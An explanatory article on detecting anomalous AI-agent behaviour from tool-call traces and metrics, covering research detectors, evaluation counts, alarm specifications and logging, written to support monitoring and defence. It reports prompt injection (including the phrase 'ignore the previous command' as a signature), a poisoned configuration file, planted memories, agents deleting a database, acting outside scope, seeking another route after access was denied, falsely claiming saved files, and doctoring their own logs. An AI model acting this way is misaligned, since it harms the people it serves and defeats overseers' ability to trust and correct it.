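# Detecting anomalous behaviour in AI agents from their actions and metrics

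## What anomaly detection means for an AI agent

Anomaly detection means describing how something normally behaves and raising an alarm when it departs from that description. Banks use it to find stolen cards, factories to find failing machines, and network administrators to find intruders. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents. An agent uses a language model to work on a task over many steps, calling tools (outside functions such as a search, a file read or a payment) and reading what they return. The evidence is which tools the agent calls, in what order, with what arguments, how often and at what cost.

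The baseline is a description of an agent's normal behaviour, and an anomaly is any behaviour that departs from it. An anomaly may be harmless. An agent that has started to follow an attacker's instructions is anomalous, but so is an agent handling a reasonable request that nobody has made before. Much of the difficulty in anomaly detection is telling these two cases apart.

### The agent loop and the records it leaves

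Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* defines an agent as a language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for logging what software does, also stresses planning, describing a model that plans and executes tasks "in a self-directed fashion".

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built an agent small enough to follow call by call. It does triage for a clinic: a patient describes some symptoms, and the agent works out which departments to visit and returns a checklist for the visit. Suppose the patient reports ankle pain and psychological discomfort. The run then goes like this:

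1. The agent calls a tool that returns the list of symptom keywords the clinic's system accepts.
2. It maps the patient's words to keywords on that list and sends them to a second tool, which recommends departments (here, orthopaedics and psychiatry).
3. It requests the visit checklist from the orthopaedics server.
4. It requests the visit checklist from the psychiatry server.
5. It combines the two and returns the result to the patient, or saves it to a file if the patient asked for that.

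The designers gave this agent a fixed workflow, but the language model still decides on each call. At step *t*, it chooses the action aₜ = π(hₜ, G, 𝒯), where hₜ is the history of all earlier actions and their results, G is the objective, 𝒯 is the set of available tools, and π is the policy, meaning whatever rule the model uses to choose an action given the other three. The loop ends when the model chooses a special "finish" action.

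The history term matters most for detection because each result is an input to every later choice. If the second tool wrongly returned "psychiatry" for a cough, the agent would then fetch the psychiatry checklist, and each later call would be reasonable given that error. Attackers can exploit this dependence through prompt injection, where they plant text in a tool's response that tells the agent to disregard its previous instructions and do something else.

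A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, but researchers differ on what it includes. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the task instruction followed by the agent's written thought, action and resulting observation at each step. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) keeps only the sequence of actions. The clinic study uses each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, on the grounds that whoever monitors an agent often cannot access its prompts or reasoning. This choice limits what a detector can find. For example, *TrajAD* counts a valid action based on flawed reasoning as an anomaly, but a log of tool calls may not show the flawed reasoning.

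Even the fullest trajectory records only the run, not the state of the world afterwards. The AI company Anthropic illustrates this with a flight-booking agent, which may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Likewise, the triage agent could tell a patient that it had saved the checklist when no such file existed.

The second kind of record is the metric time series, a number measured repeatedly over time: tool calls per task, error rate, or tokens used (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). Metrics are cheap to store and easy to plot, and they throw away most of the detail. In the clinic data, normal runs averaged 4.67 tool calls. Runs in which the researchers had scrambled the link between symptoms and departments averaged 6.63. So if the daily average at a real clinic climbed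 from 4.7 to 6.6, somebody should probably take a look, though the number alone would not show which patients had gone to the wrong department. A single bad referral among hundreds of good ones would hardly move the average at all. (Nor do these two averages show how well a call count would separate individual runs, since that depends on how widely the counts scatter.)

Both records come from outside the model, whereas some other methods inspect its internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs.

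### Describing normal behaviour or describing bad behaviour

An operator can use these records to raise alarms in two ways. The first is to describe known bad behaviour and flag whatever matches, which is known in computer security as misuse detection or signature detection. Anything that matches no description passes as normal. The second is anomaly detection proper, which is to describe normal behaviour and flag everything else.

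For the triage agent, a list of bad behaviour might include searching the disk for sensitive files, or receiving a tool response that contains the words "ignore the previous command". The clinic tests included both kinds of attack. Rules like these need no history of past runs, seldom fire on ordinary work if they are narrow, and make each alarm easy to explain. But they catch only behaviour that someone anticipated, and an attacker who rewords the planted instruction may evade the second rule. In *TraceAegis*, Liu and colleagues mainly object that comprehensive rules take extensive manual effort and still leave gaps.

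Their own detector describes normal behaviour and accepts a run only if it passes two tests, written as Normal(P) = Struc(P) ∧ Sem(P), where P is the sequence of calls and ∧ means "and". The structural test checks whether the calls follow an order seen in earlier normal runs. An agent that contacted orthopaedics before looking up any keywords would fail it. The semantic test checks whether the contents of the calls are consistent with each other. If the agent makes its calls in a normal order but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the semantic test should catch the mistake.

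This approach has the clearest advantage when no single part of an attack looks malicious. At a technology company, Liu and colleagues tested their detector on an agent that hunts for software vulnerabilities in five stages: collecting context, preprocessing it, analysing the code, verifying the findings at runtime and writing the report. Testers hid a payload in a configuration file. When the agent fetched the file, its settings changed and it started writing the report before verifying anything. No single call was suspicious, and the file contained no overtly malicious text for a signature to match. The detector flagged 132 of the 140 path anomalies the testers crafted (94.3%).

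That is good evidence for the principle, but weaker evidence for how well the method would work elsewhere. The agent followed a nearly fixed path, which made its normal behaviour easy to describe, and the study does not report the number of false alarms for this exercise.

A detector that relies on a description of normal behaviour will always be prone to false alarms. If the clinic opened a new department, the first patient whom the agent correctly sent there would set off an alarm. The detector also misses harmful behaviour that resembles the baseline. If the recommending tool was already sending patients with coughs to psychiatry during the weeks when the operators recorded the baseline, the detector will treat that mistake as normal every time. It will also miss an attacker who can get what they want through the usual calls, in the usual order and with plausible contents.

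### Scores, alarms and how to count mistakes

Some detectors only label behaviour as normal or anomalous. Others return an anomaly score, a number that measures how far a run or a reading departs from the baseline, and an operator picks the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more of the bad runs but also flags more of the acceptable ones. Advani trained a small neural network to score trajectories, tried different thresholds on runs held back from training, and kept the one with the best F1, a summary measure explained below.

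Any detection method has four possible outcomes for each run. The counts here come from the clinic triage test in *TraceAegis*, with DeepSeek-V3 as the detector's language model. *TraceAegis* reports the counts of 289 and 11 directly, and the other two follow from its precision and accuracy figures.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 300 abnormal runs | 289 correct alarms | 11 missed detections |
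| 300 normal runs | 10 false alarms | 290 correctly passed |

A missed detection is a run that should have raised an alarm and did not. A false alarm is an alarm on acceptable behaviour. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall is the share of the runs deserving an alarm that got one: 289 / 300 = 0.963.
- Precision is the share of alarms that were correct: 289 / (289 + 10) = 0.967.
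- The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable runs that raised an alarm: 10 / 300, or 3.3%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.965.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.55.

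Precision and recall are often more informative than the F1 score that combines them. Liu and colleagues also gave the same runs to DeepSeek-V3 without their profile of normal behaviour, making it an LLM judge (a language model asked to read a trajectory and decide whether something is wrong with it). Its precision was high, at 0.940, but its recall was 0.777, so it missed 67 of the 300 abnormal runs, while the full detector missed 11. In this test, the profile helped mostly by catching anomalies the judge missed, and only slightly by reducing false alarms.

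A detector can also get a fairly high F1 without telling normal runs from abnormal ones. If it raised an alarm on all 600 clinic runs, half of which are abnormal, it would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Advani's main test used 836 deliberately corrupted trajectories and 1,000 good ones, and flagging all of them would score about 0.63. Two standard outlier-finding methods in that test, the isolation forest and the one-class support vector machine, did worse, with F1 scores of 0.53 and 0.55. Precision depends heavily on the share of runs that are abnormal, and a working clinic should expect far less than half.

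### From user profiles to programs that choose their own steps

The idea of monitoring behaviour this way is decades older than language models. In 1980 James P. Anderson outlined tools to help administrators review audit trails, the logs of who had used which files and systems. Dorothy Denning's 1987 model automated this review. The system keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares every new audit record with the matching profile, updates the profile when necessary, and reports whatever does not fit. If a payroll clerk usually logs in on weekday mornings and opens the same few files, the system would report the clerk's account for compiling programs at three in the morning, even if nobody had seen that kind of attack before.

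Denning's model did not depend on any one kind of computer, weakness or intrusion, and it became the basis of many later systems. An early example, the Intrusion Detection Expert System at the research institute SRI International, was already combining the two strategies in the 1980s, using both statistical profiles and rules for known intrusions. Later work profiled programs instead of people, most famously when Stephanie Forrest's group recorded the short sequences of system calls that a program makes when it is running normally.

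A conventional program is easier to profile than an agent because its code fixes which calls can follow which. In an agent, the language model chooses the next step from the history so far, so two runs of the same request can differ and both be right. For example, an agent handling a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort may consult orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the reverse, and the patient gets the same two checklists either way.

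The number of possible sequences grows quickly with each extra department visited. The triage agent has 18 department servers, which allow 18 × 17 = 306 ordered visits to two departments and 18 × 17 × 16 = 4,896 to three, while the benchmark contains 1,300 normal runs. Most of those triples would never come up, since few patients need, for example, paediatrics, urology and oncology on the same day. Still, a baseline that stored whole sequences and flagged every new one would keep raising alarms on correct work, so Liu and colleagues cut runs into smaller units before comparing them.

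The clinic agent is a simple case. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes a triage agent for patients whom clinicians monitor remotely. It has 21 tools across three services and chooses among them based on the clinical context, with no fixed sequence for retrieving records. It then assigns one of four severity levels, from "not an issue" to an emergency that calls for clinical outreach within 60 minutes. If this agent skips a patient's older records, that could be a mistake or good judgement about that patient, and a list of its tool calls isn't enough to tell which.

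The written instructions for that agent suggest that a description of acceptable behaviour might instead need to limit the agent's reasons for acting. Under them, the agent must not escalate a case solely because the patient has had no recent clinical contact, has a longstanding uncontrolled chronic disease, or has many other illnesses, unless there is evidence of acute instability. One run could therefore follow the instructions and another break them, even if both made the same calls and assigned the same severity level.

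## Deciding which behaviour should raise an alarm

An anomaly detector measures how unusual a run is, but its operator wants to know whether something has gone wrong. The table gives an example of agent behaviour for each combination of rare or common and harmful or harmless, along with the result from a detector that raises an alarm on all rare behaviour and nothing else.

| | Rare | Common |
|---|---|---|
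| Harmful | An agent deletes a production database (correct alarm) | An agent reads files it doesn't need on every run (missed detection) |
| Harmless | An agent fetches records for someone who logs in once a year (false alarm) | An agent works at 3 a.m. (correctly passed) |

According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the whole database and its backups. The chief executive claimed that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. A baseline of routine runs would presumably contain nothing like this, so almost any detector should flag it, though perhaps too late to save the data.

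Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* cites a healthcare security leader's example of an authorised user who might log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. An agent fetching records for that person would show the same irregular pattern, and a detector that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious would flag the agent's legitimate work.

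Harmful behaviour is hardest to detect as an anomaly when it is common. Suppose an invoice agent needs one customer's record but opens the entire customer folder every time, because somebody gave it access to the folder during setup. A detector whose baseline comes from those runs will treat opening the folder as normal and raise no alarm.

There is some indirect evidence that agents overstep in this way. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders, done for the vendor Cequence Security, in which 65% said that an agent had acted outside its intended scope. Of those, 29.2% (about 38 people) reported a measurable impact such as data exposure or financial loss. The survey counted companies with at least one such action, so it does not measure how often any single agent oversteps. But its report describes how overstepping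 could become routine, as an agent keeps its standing permissions while the gap between them and what each task needs widens.

*Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a TechRadar article by a security executive at the vendor Exabeam, points out that agents may legitimately run around the clock and contact dozens of services within seconds. Either behaviour would look alarming in an employee, so a baseline learned from staff would flag such an agent constantly. The remedy is to learn the baseline from agents instead.

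A more accurate measure of rarity would not correct the mistakes about the invoice agent and the yearly visitor, because the agent's behaviour is in fact common and the visitor's is rare. To correct them, somebody has to add information about which behaviour is acceptable.

### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Researchers usually divide anomalies into three types. A point anomaly is a single action or reading that stands out on its own, like the deletion at PocketOS.

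A contextual anomaly is ordinary in general but unusual in its circumstances. Suppose a customer-support agent has completed 10,000 runs and issued a refund in 500 of them. Customers asked for a refund in 1,000 runs, and 496 of the refunds went to them. The other 4 went to customers who had asked for something else. Then

- P(refund) = 500 / 10,000 = 5%
- P(refund | no request) = 4 / 9,000 ≈ 0.04%

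A detector that only counts tool calls will treat all 500 refunds as routine. If it also uses the customer's request, it will find that 4 of them are of a kind that occurs once in 2,250 runs.

An earlier step in the same run can also make an action suspicious. After meeting a refusal, an OpenAI agent tried another route and reached restricted parts of an Australian Medicare website. Requesting a page is normal for a research agent, but Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that a monitoring system should treat a denial followed by a different attempt as a red flag.

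In a collective anomaly, each part looks ordinary and only the group is unusual. An agent might check a file and then edit it, forty times in a row. The group may also consist of many agents. Arora's example is the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face, in which roughly 700 OpenAI agents worked together and, he said, none looked suspicious individually. That seems too strong, since The Indian Express also reports that about a fifth of them had tried to doctor the logs of their own actions, which is suspicious even in a single agent. Still, coordination on that scale is hard to see from one agent's record.

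Arora warned that an agent may gradually gain access to more tools and systems without anyone reassessing whether its original task still justifies them. Week-to-week comparisons would show only small changes. Comparing the agent's current tools with the list somebody originally approved would show the whole difference, if such a list exists.

### Two published definitions

Researchers who build detectors have to commit themselves to a definition, if only to label their test data. Liu and colleagues, in *TrajAD*, sort anomalies into three types:

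- **Task failure.** The agent does not complete the task, either because it takes a valid action for a flawed reason or because it takes an incorrect action that causes an error.
- **Process inefficiency.** The agent completes the task but takes redundant steps.
- **Unwarranted continuation.** The agent carries on when it should stop. The task may be impossible, in which case the agent makes up a plan instead of reporting the problem, or the task may already be finished.

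Formally, a trajectory T is inefficient if some trajectory T′ achieves the same outcome with |T′| < |T|, where |T| is the number of steps in T. This test is very strict, because a run passes only if no shorter run could achieve the same outcome.

If a run counted as anomalous whenever a shorter one would have produced the same result, few real runs would count as normal. Say an agent is looking for a contract in five folders and finds it in the fourth. Opening the fourth folder first would have made the run shorter, but the agent had no way of knowing that. Or say a coding agent fixes a bug and then runs the tests, which all pass. Skipping the tests would have been quicker and left the same code, so this run would count as anomalous because the agent checked its work.

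Small lapses also add up. If a task has 20 necessary steps, and each has an independent 5% chance of adding an unnecessary one, only about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰) will have no unnecessary steps. The other 64% would count as anomalies if a single unnecessary step were enough to flag a run.

The *TrajAD* dataset uses a more forgiving standard. Its normal runs are expert demonstrations that a validator model screened for sound reasoning rather than minimum length. Liu and colleagues created the inefficient runs by inserting loops (A → B → A) or detours (A → C → B) into the normal ones. In one example, an agent repeats a cleaning action without changing the final state. An operator could use a similar definition and, for example, raise an alarm when an agent makes the same call with the same arguments three times and gets the same answer each time.

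*TraceAegis* has a different weakness. A run must pass both a structural and a semantic test, and the structural test accepts only familiar orders of calls, so any run with a new structure counts as abnormal, even if it works. Liu and colleagues treat "abnormal" as a reason to look closely at a run, not as proof of an attack. But their benchmark divides abnormal runs into "unseen and malicious" and seen but abnormal, with no category for unseen, harmless runs. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how the detector would treat legitimate new behaviour, which would probably cause most of the false alarms.

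The set of accepted relations between tools also never shrinks, because new runs can only add to it. If the clinic stops sending patients to a department, the old route will still pass the structural test.

The definitions disagree about quite ordinary cases. Here is how each would apply, as written, to some runs of the clinic triage agent.

| What the agent does | *TrajAD* | *TraceAegis* |
|---|---|---|
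| Sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department | Task failure | Abnormal, because the contents don't fit |
| Fetches the orthopaedics checklist twice | Inefficient | Normal, if the order of calls is familiar |
| Correctly sends a patient to a newly opened department | Normal | Abnormal, because the step is new |
| Claims to have saved a checklist when the file server is down | Unwarranted continuation | Probably normal, if the agent made no unusual call |

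Neither definition explicitly covers whether the agent had permission to act. An agent might complete its task without wasting a step by going through a system it had no permission to enter. One could call this unwarranted continuation, because the task was impossible within the agent's permissions, but *TrajAD* uses that term to describe an agent that invents a plan, and here the plan worked. *TraceAegis* would flag the route if it was new, but its structural test would pass a route the agent was already using when the operators recorded the baseline.

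### The closed-world problem

Security researchers were debating the limits of learned baselines long before anyone deployed language-model agents. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect network intrusions despite extensive research on the subject. They argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds. The "closed world" of the title is the assumption that the examples of normal behaviour cover every normal case, so anything else must be suspect. They gave several reasons why this assumption fails on networks, which apply to agents to varying degrees.

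Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at recognising novelty. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector typically has only examples of normal behaviour. This problem is at least as bad for an open-ended agent as for a computer network, because users can ask for something new every day and the agent can find a new way of doing it.

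Normal network traffic varies greatly, even over short periods. Normal agent behaviour does too, and an agent's whole pattern of tool use may also change suddenly when the operator replaces the underlying language model.

The consequences of mistakes also matter. A bad book recommendation does little harm, but every false alarm about an intrusion takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can be very expensive. For agents, the consequences are sometimes less serious. *TrajAD*'s detector works inside the agent's loop so that the agent can return to the state before the error and try again, and a false alarm would then lead to a repeated step instead of an investigation. This only helps with reversible actions. An agent can't take back an email, and it may not be able to take back a payment.

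Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between a report that something is unusual and an explanation that an analyst can act on. This gap may be easier to close for agents, because an agent usually has a written assignment that an analyst can compare with its actions. But that depends on what was recorded. Help Net Security notes that a log entry can record that an agent opened a file, while the assignment helps explain whether it had a reason to. One software company's security chief gave the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic and still struggle to work out which agent produced it, let alone what it had been asked to do.

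The remaining difficulty is evaluation. Realistic, labelled network data was scarce in 2010, partly because organisations do not like to share their traffic. The shortage is much less severe for agents, because researchers can manufacture much of the data. To build the *TrajAD* dataset of more than 60,000 trajectories, researchers took existing expert runs, inserted faults into copies of them and had a language model write the rest of each faulty run. However, a detector that finds inserted faults may not find faults that arise by themselves.

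The argument about the variety of normal behaviour seems stronger for open-ended agents than it was for networks. But many agents are not open-ended, and Sommer and Paxson themselves advised keeping a detector's scope narrow. The clinic triage agent has thousands of possible routes through its departments, but *TraceAegis* splits runs into units that each lead to one department, which leaves 18 referral paths to learn. A few weeks of ordinary work might cover nearly all of them, so the order of calls is close to a closed world.

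The contents of the calls are less predictable, since patients can describe their symptoms however they like. Some false alarms remain even with fixed workflows. The other agent in the *TraceAegis* benchmark handles purchasing requests for a car manufacturer. It looks up the item's category, finds the right track for the budget and purchasing method, and submits the proposal. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, the detector had a precision of 0.930 and a recall of 0.933 on this agent. If the test used 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, as the clinic test did, the detector raised 280 correct alarms and 21 false ones, which means false alarms on 7% of normal runs. At that rate, a company with 1,000 legitimate purchasing requests a day would get about 70 false alarms daily.

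### What security teams report

Security professionals are divided over whether they can define normal behaviour for their existing agents. In a survey released by the security company Abnormal AI in November 2026, 46% of respondents said they were "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. IT Brew reports that the survey sampled 525 professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and that 43.6% had difficulty defining a baseline. The two percentages may come from different questions.

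About two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective, so only around 14% fell in between, an oddly polarised result. Perhaps the confident teams run narrow agents and the others run open-ended ones, or perhaps some teams haven't tried yet. The published figures don't show why. Help Net Security adds that only about half of the organisations maintain baselines for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. Yet about 72% of respondents considered themselves better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

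The survey measured how effective people think they are, and nobody checked their detectors. Abnormal AI's *News & Press* page also advertises a product that detects risky or malicious agent behaviour, so the company benefits if readers conclude that they need help with it. The finding is still plausible. Patricia Titus, a security executive at the company, explained it to IT Brew by saying that organisations often do not know which agents they have or who is responsible for them. She advised them to make an inventory and give every agent an owner, who should then set the baseline.

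### Writing an alarm specification

The owner can start by writing down what the agent is allowed to do, before collecting data on what it usually does. Arora told The Indian Express that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and that many organisations will end up checking agents against a vague, unwritten idea of good behaviour. The written boundary can be called an alarm specification, and it needs five entries.

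1. **Purpose.** State what the agent is for and what a finished task looks like. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 59% of organisations reported clear documentation of their agents' purpose, so a large minority would have to begin here.
2. **Permitted tools and data.** List the tools, and for each one the data it may touch and the use it is for. A bare list of tools would miss an agent that uses an authorised tool for a purpose nobody intended, which Arora counts among the behaviours that monitoring is most likely to miss.
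3. **Authority.** Say whose permissions the agent acts under and who can approve an exception. An agent may enter a system that the person who assigned the task never uses directly, and an analyst can't judge that step without knowing on whose behalf the agent took it.
4. **Stopping conditions.** Say when the task is done, when it counts as impossible, and how many calls or how much time the agent may use before it has to ask.
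5. **After a refusal.** Separate technical failures from denials. Trying again after a server times out is sensible. Looking for another way in after a server denies access should raise an alarm.

The following table gives the entries for the clinic triage agent and for a research agent that collects health-spending figures for an analyst. The numerical limits are illustrative.

| | Clinic triage agent | Research agent |
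|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Match a patient's symptoms to departments and return the checklists | Answer the analyst's question with published figures, naming the source of each |
| Permitted tools and data | The triage server, the 18 department servers, and a tool that writes one checklist file; no reading of other files | Web search, public web pages and one working folder; no logins, and no guessing of unpublished addresses |
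| Authority | The patient's own request; the head of triage approves exceptions | The analyst's permissions, even if the agent's account can reach more; the data owner approves exceptions |
| Stopping conditions | The patient has the checklists, or no department fits and staff take over, or the agent has made 15 calls | The question has an answer, or the figures turn out not to be public, or the agent has made 300 calls |
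| After a refusal | Retry once after a timeout; after a denial, stop and tell staff | Retry once after a timeout; after a denial, report it and ask the analyst before seeking the same data elsewhere |

A programmer could turn almost every entry for the clinic agent into a rule that needs no judgement, but this is harder for the research agent. Suppose a government portal denies the research agent access to a table, and it then comes across the same figures in a newspaper article. Strictly, it should have asked the analyst before looking, but most people would probably excuse this if the article turned up in a search that was already under way.

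Worked examples help with cases like this. Scale AI, which tests agents for businesses, begins each project by listing categories of harm, usually about 15, and writing safe, bad and borderline examples for each, as its safety lead explained in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*. For the research agent's refusal entry, the safe example might be reporting the denial, and the bad one might be trying unpublished addresses on the same portal. The newspaper article would be a borderline example, with a note on what the owner decided.

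Rules can also conflict. In the same article, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, described an agent that must not access personal data but must also answer a user's question that requires it. The specification should therefore rank the rules, so that neither the agent nor the person reading the alarm has to guess which takes priority.

The owner also has to decide what an alarm does. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Brian Golumbeck of the security firm Optiv recommended stopping an agent that tries to act outside its scope, or asking somebody to decide whether to permit the action. That makes sense when an agent breaches its specification, but it would be excessive for behaviour that is permitted but unusual. If the research agent normally reads 40 pages for a question and one day reads 250, it has broken no rule. It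 may be stuck, or the question may be hard, and the owner could reasonably let the run finish and look at the record afterwards.

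## Recording behaviour and building the baseline

To check an agent against its alarm specification, an operator needs logs that record the details its rules depend on. For example, the research agent's rule on refusals allows one retry after a timeout but none after a denial. If the log records both as "failed", the operator cannot tell whether a single retry broke the rule.

### Where to record

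The tool gateway, a server that forwards the agent's calls to the tools, is one of the places to record behaviour. It can log the arguments and result of every call it receives, including calls it refuses, and an agent with no access to the server can't alter the log. But the gateway usually receives neither the user's request nor the agent's reasoning. Its log also omits anything that bypasses the gateway, such as a web request from a script the agent wrote and ran.

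The agent framework, the software that runs the agent's loop, handles the request, the prompts and the model's replies as well as the calls. Its log can therefore be the most complete, but it contains only the events that the developers chose to report. If the agent runs a script, the log may include the command that started the script but not the files the script opened. The agent may also be able to tamper with this log, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to do with theirs.

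To find out what such scripts do, the operator can record on the host, the machine where the agent runs. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built a monitor using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the core of the operating system. The monitor marks the agent's process and spreads the mark by four rules:

- Any process that a marked process starts inherits the mark.
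- Any file that a marked process writes to gets the mark.
- Any process that reads a marked file gets the mark.
- When a marked process ends, the process that started it gets the mark.

An agent might save a script to disk that a scheduled job runs an hour later, copying some customer records. The framework's log would contain only the file write, but the marks would connect the job to the agent. In a controlled test, Cui and colleagues reconstructed a chain that passed between processes through a file and did not appear in the application's own trace. The monitor slowed their test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

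The marks spread widely. For example, if a backup program reads one marked file, everything it writes afterwards is marked too. The monitor spreads marks only after an operation succeeds, so operators who want a record of refused attempts have to log them separately. It also doesn't try to infer why the agent acted. According to Cui and colleagues, an earlier system called *AgentSight* (2025) does try to, by matching decrypted traffic between the agent and its model to events on the host and having a second language model interpret the result.

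Every record needs an identifier for its run. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, requires a conversation ID on every record that it groups into a session, and tells customers to give each agent a unique name. Without these labels, the calls from two simultaneous runs could get mixed up, and one agent might seem to have read one customer's file and emailed it to another customer.

### What the tracing standard covers

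OpenTelemetry's conventions describe a run as a set of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start and end times and a link to the larger operation it belongs to. The conventions treat some details as routine and others as opt-in, which an operator has to switch on.

| Routine, where available | Opt-in |
|---|---|
| Agent's name, ID and version | Messages to and from the model, including tool arguments and results |
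| Conversation ID | The agent's standing instructions |
| Model requested and model that replied | Definitions of the available tools |
| Input and output tokens | Search queries and the documents retrieved |
| Type of error, and why the model stopped | |

The search entries come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, and the rest from its page on agents. With the routine fields alone, an operator could count calls, tokens and errors, but could not find the refunds that no customer had asked for. The conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data, which is a good reason not to keep them by default. But some detectors need them. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* lists capturing prompts and responses among its requirements. An operator could compromise by extracting a few facts from each message, such as whether the payee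 is on the approved list, and then deleting the text. Nobody could then extract new facts from the deleted messages.

The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release there as of 21 August. Greptime (2026) lists the changes in each recent version, one of which renamed the field for the model's provider. After such an upgrade, a detector that still reads the old field will find it empty and may flag every run as anomalous. Storing the version of the conventions with each log helps.

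*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that OpenTelemetry spans do not record how fresh a memory is, and that an out-of-date memory at step 3 can cause a failure at step 18. For agents that store notes between tasks, the operator should therefore also log which notes the agent retrieved and when it wrote them.

### Turning a run into features

A detector usually works with features, which are numbers or categories computed from the log. Here is an invented run in which the research agent looks for health-spending figures. The last column gives the length of the model's prompt when it chose each call.

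| Call | Start (s) | Tool | Argument | Result | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Search | "health spending per person" | Success | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3 | Open page | Statistics portal, overview | Timeout after 30 s | 3,000 |
| 3 | 35 | Open page | Statistics portal, overview | Success | 3,100 |
| 4 | 40 | Open page | Statistics portal, table 7 | Denied | 5,600 |
| 5 | 44 | Open page | Table 7, with the address altered | Denied | 5,700 |
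| 6 | 48 | Search | "health spending table 7 figures" | Success | 5,800 |
| 7 | 52 | Open page | Newspaper article | Success | 6,800 |
| 8 | 58 | Write file | Answer, in the working folder | Success at 60 s | 9,000 |

1. Count the calls to each tool. There are 2 searches, 5 page requests and 1 file write.
2. Count the adjacent pairs. Eight calls make seven pairs: search → open twice, open → open three times, open → search once and open → write once. If the agent had written its answer before reading anything, the tool counts would have been the same, but the pairs would not.
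3. Sort the arguments into categories. The exact text of a search is nearly always new, so comparing it directly would make every run look unusual. Useful categories here are the website (four page requests went to the portal and one to a newspaper) and the folder (the file stayed where it should).
4. Add up the tokens. The total is 41,000, although the longest prompt had only 9,000, because the model rereads the whole history at every step. Long runs will therefore look more extreme when measured in tokens than in calls.
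5. Measure the duration. The run took 60 seconds, half of it waiting for one page. Waiting time should be a separate feature, or a slow website will look like a change in the agent.
6. Classify the failures. There was one timeout, followed by one retry with the same arguments. There were two denials, and after the first of them the agent made one altered attempt on the same site.

A plain error count would be 3, which might be ordinary. The altered attempt is the feature that matters, because it breaks the agent's specification. Calls 6 and 7 also break it, because the agent was supposed to ask the analyst before looking for the same figures elsewhere. None of these counts shows that, so somebody has to read the second search and recognise what it was for.

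Denials can also be hard to count because some websites refuse access by returning an ordinary page with a refusal message, which the log records as a success. *Towards an Agent Operating System* makes the general point that the standard web code for success is not evidence that a result is correct.

### Choosing what to compare with

Suppose a research agent jumps from its usual 40 pages per question to 250. Whether that is anomalous depends on the baseline it is compared with.

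| Reference | Finding | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own past | It usually reads 40 pages | Unusual |
| Other agents in the same role | They read 30 to 60 | Unusual |
| Earlier runs of the same task type | Comparisons of many countries take 220 to 280 | Normal |
| The written specification | The limit is 300 calls | Permitted |
| A paired rerun | Without one stored memory, the agent reads 45 | The memory caused the extra reading |

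The TechRadar article argues for judging an agent against its own past behaviour, including the applications, data and privileges it normally uses. For example, a finance agent would be expected to open the accounting system, but its use of the HR system may need a closer look. However, any bad behaviour in the agent's past becomes part of its baseline. Comparing the agent with others in the same role can reveal bad behaviour that is unique to it, but not behaviour they all share because they run on the same model.

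Task type is often the best reference for an agent with varied work, if the operator can sort runs into types and has enough of each. The specification is the only reference that doesn't depend on past behaviour, so every agent should have one, whatever else the operator uses.

A paired rerun tests only whether the agent would have behaved differently if one thing had been different. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask this about an agent's stored memories in *DriftGuard*. During ordinary tasks, an agent can retrieve and act on a memory that is misleading or that an attacker planted. They call the resulting change in behaviour "memory drift", although it may be sudden.

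In one example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious by the usual measures but is harmless. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. Changing only the memory with the address stops the agent from leaking the customer's credentials.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Restore the agent, its tools and its environment to their state just before an action.
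2. Continue from there with the original memories. Then restore the same state and continue again after a language model has rewritten one memory, removing any suspected harmful instruction and keeping the useful facts. The agent's model and random seed stay the same.
3. Compare the next action in each continuation. It counts as changed if the tool, the arguments, or the set or order of calls differs.
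4. Let both continuations finish. Check whether rewriting the memory prevented an attack, prevented a policy violation or rescued a failed task.
5. Repeat three times and take the majority answer to each of the four questions in steps 3 and 4.

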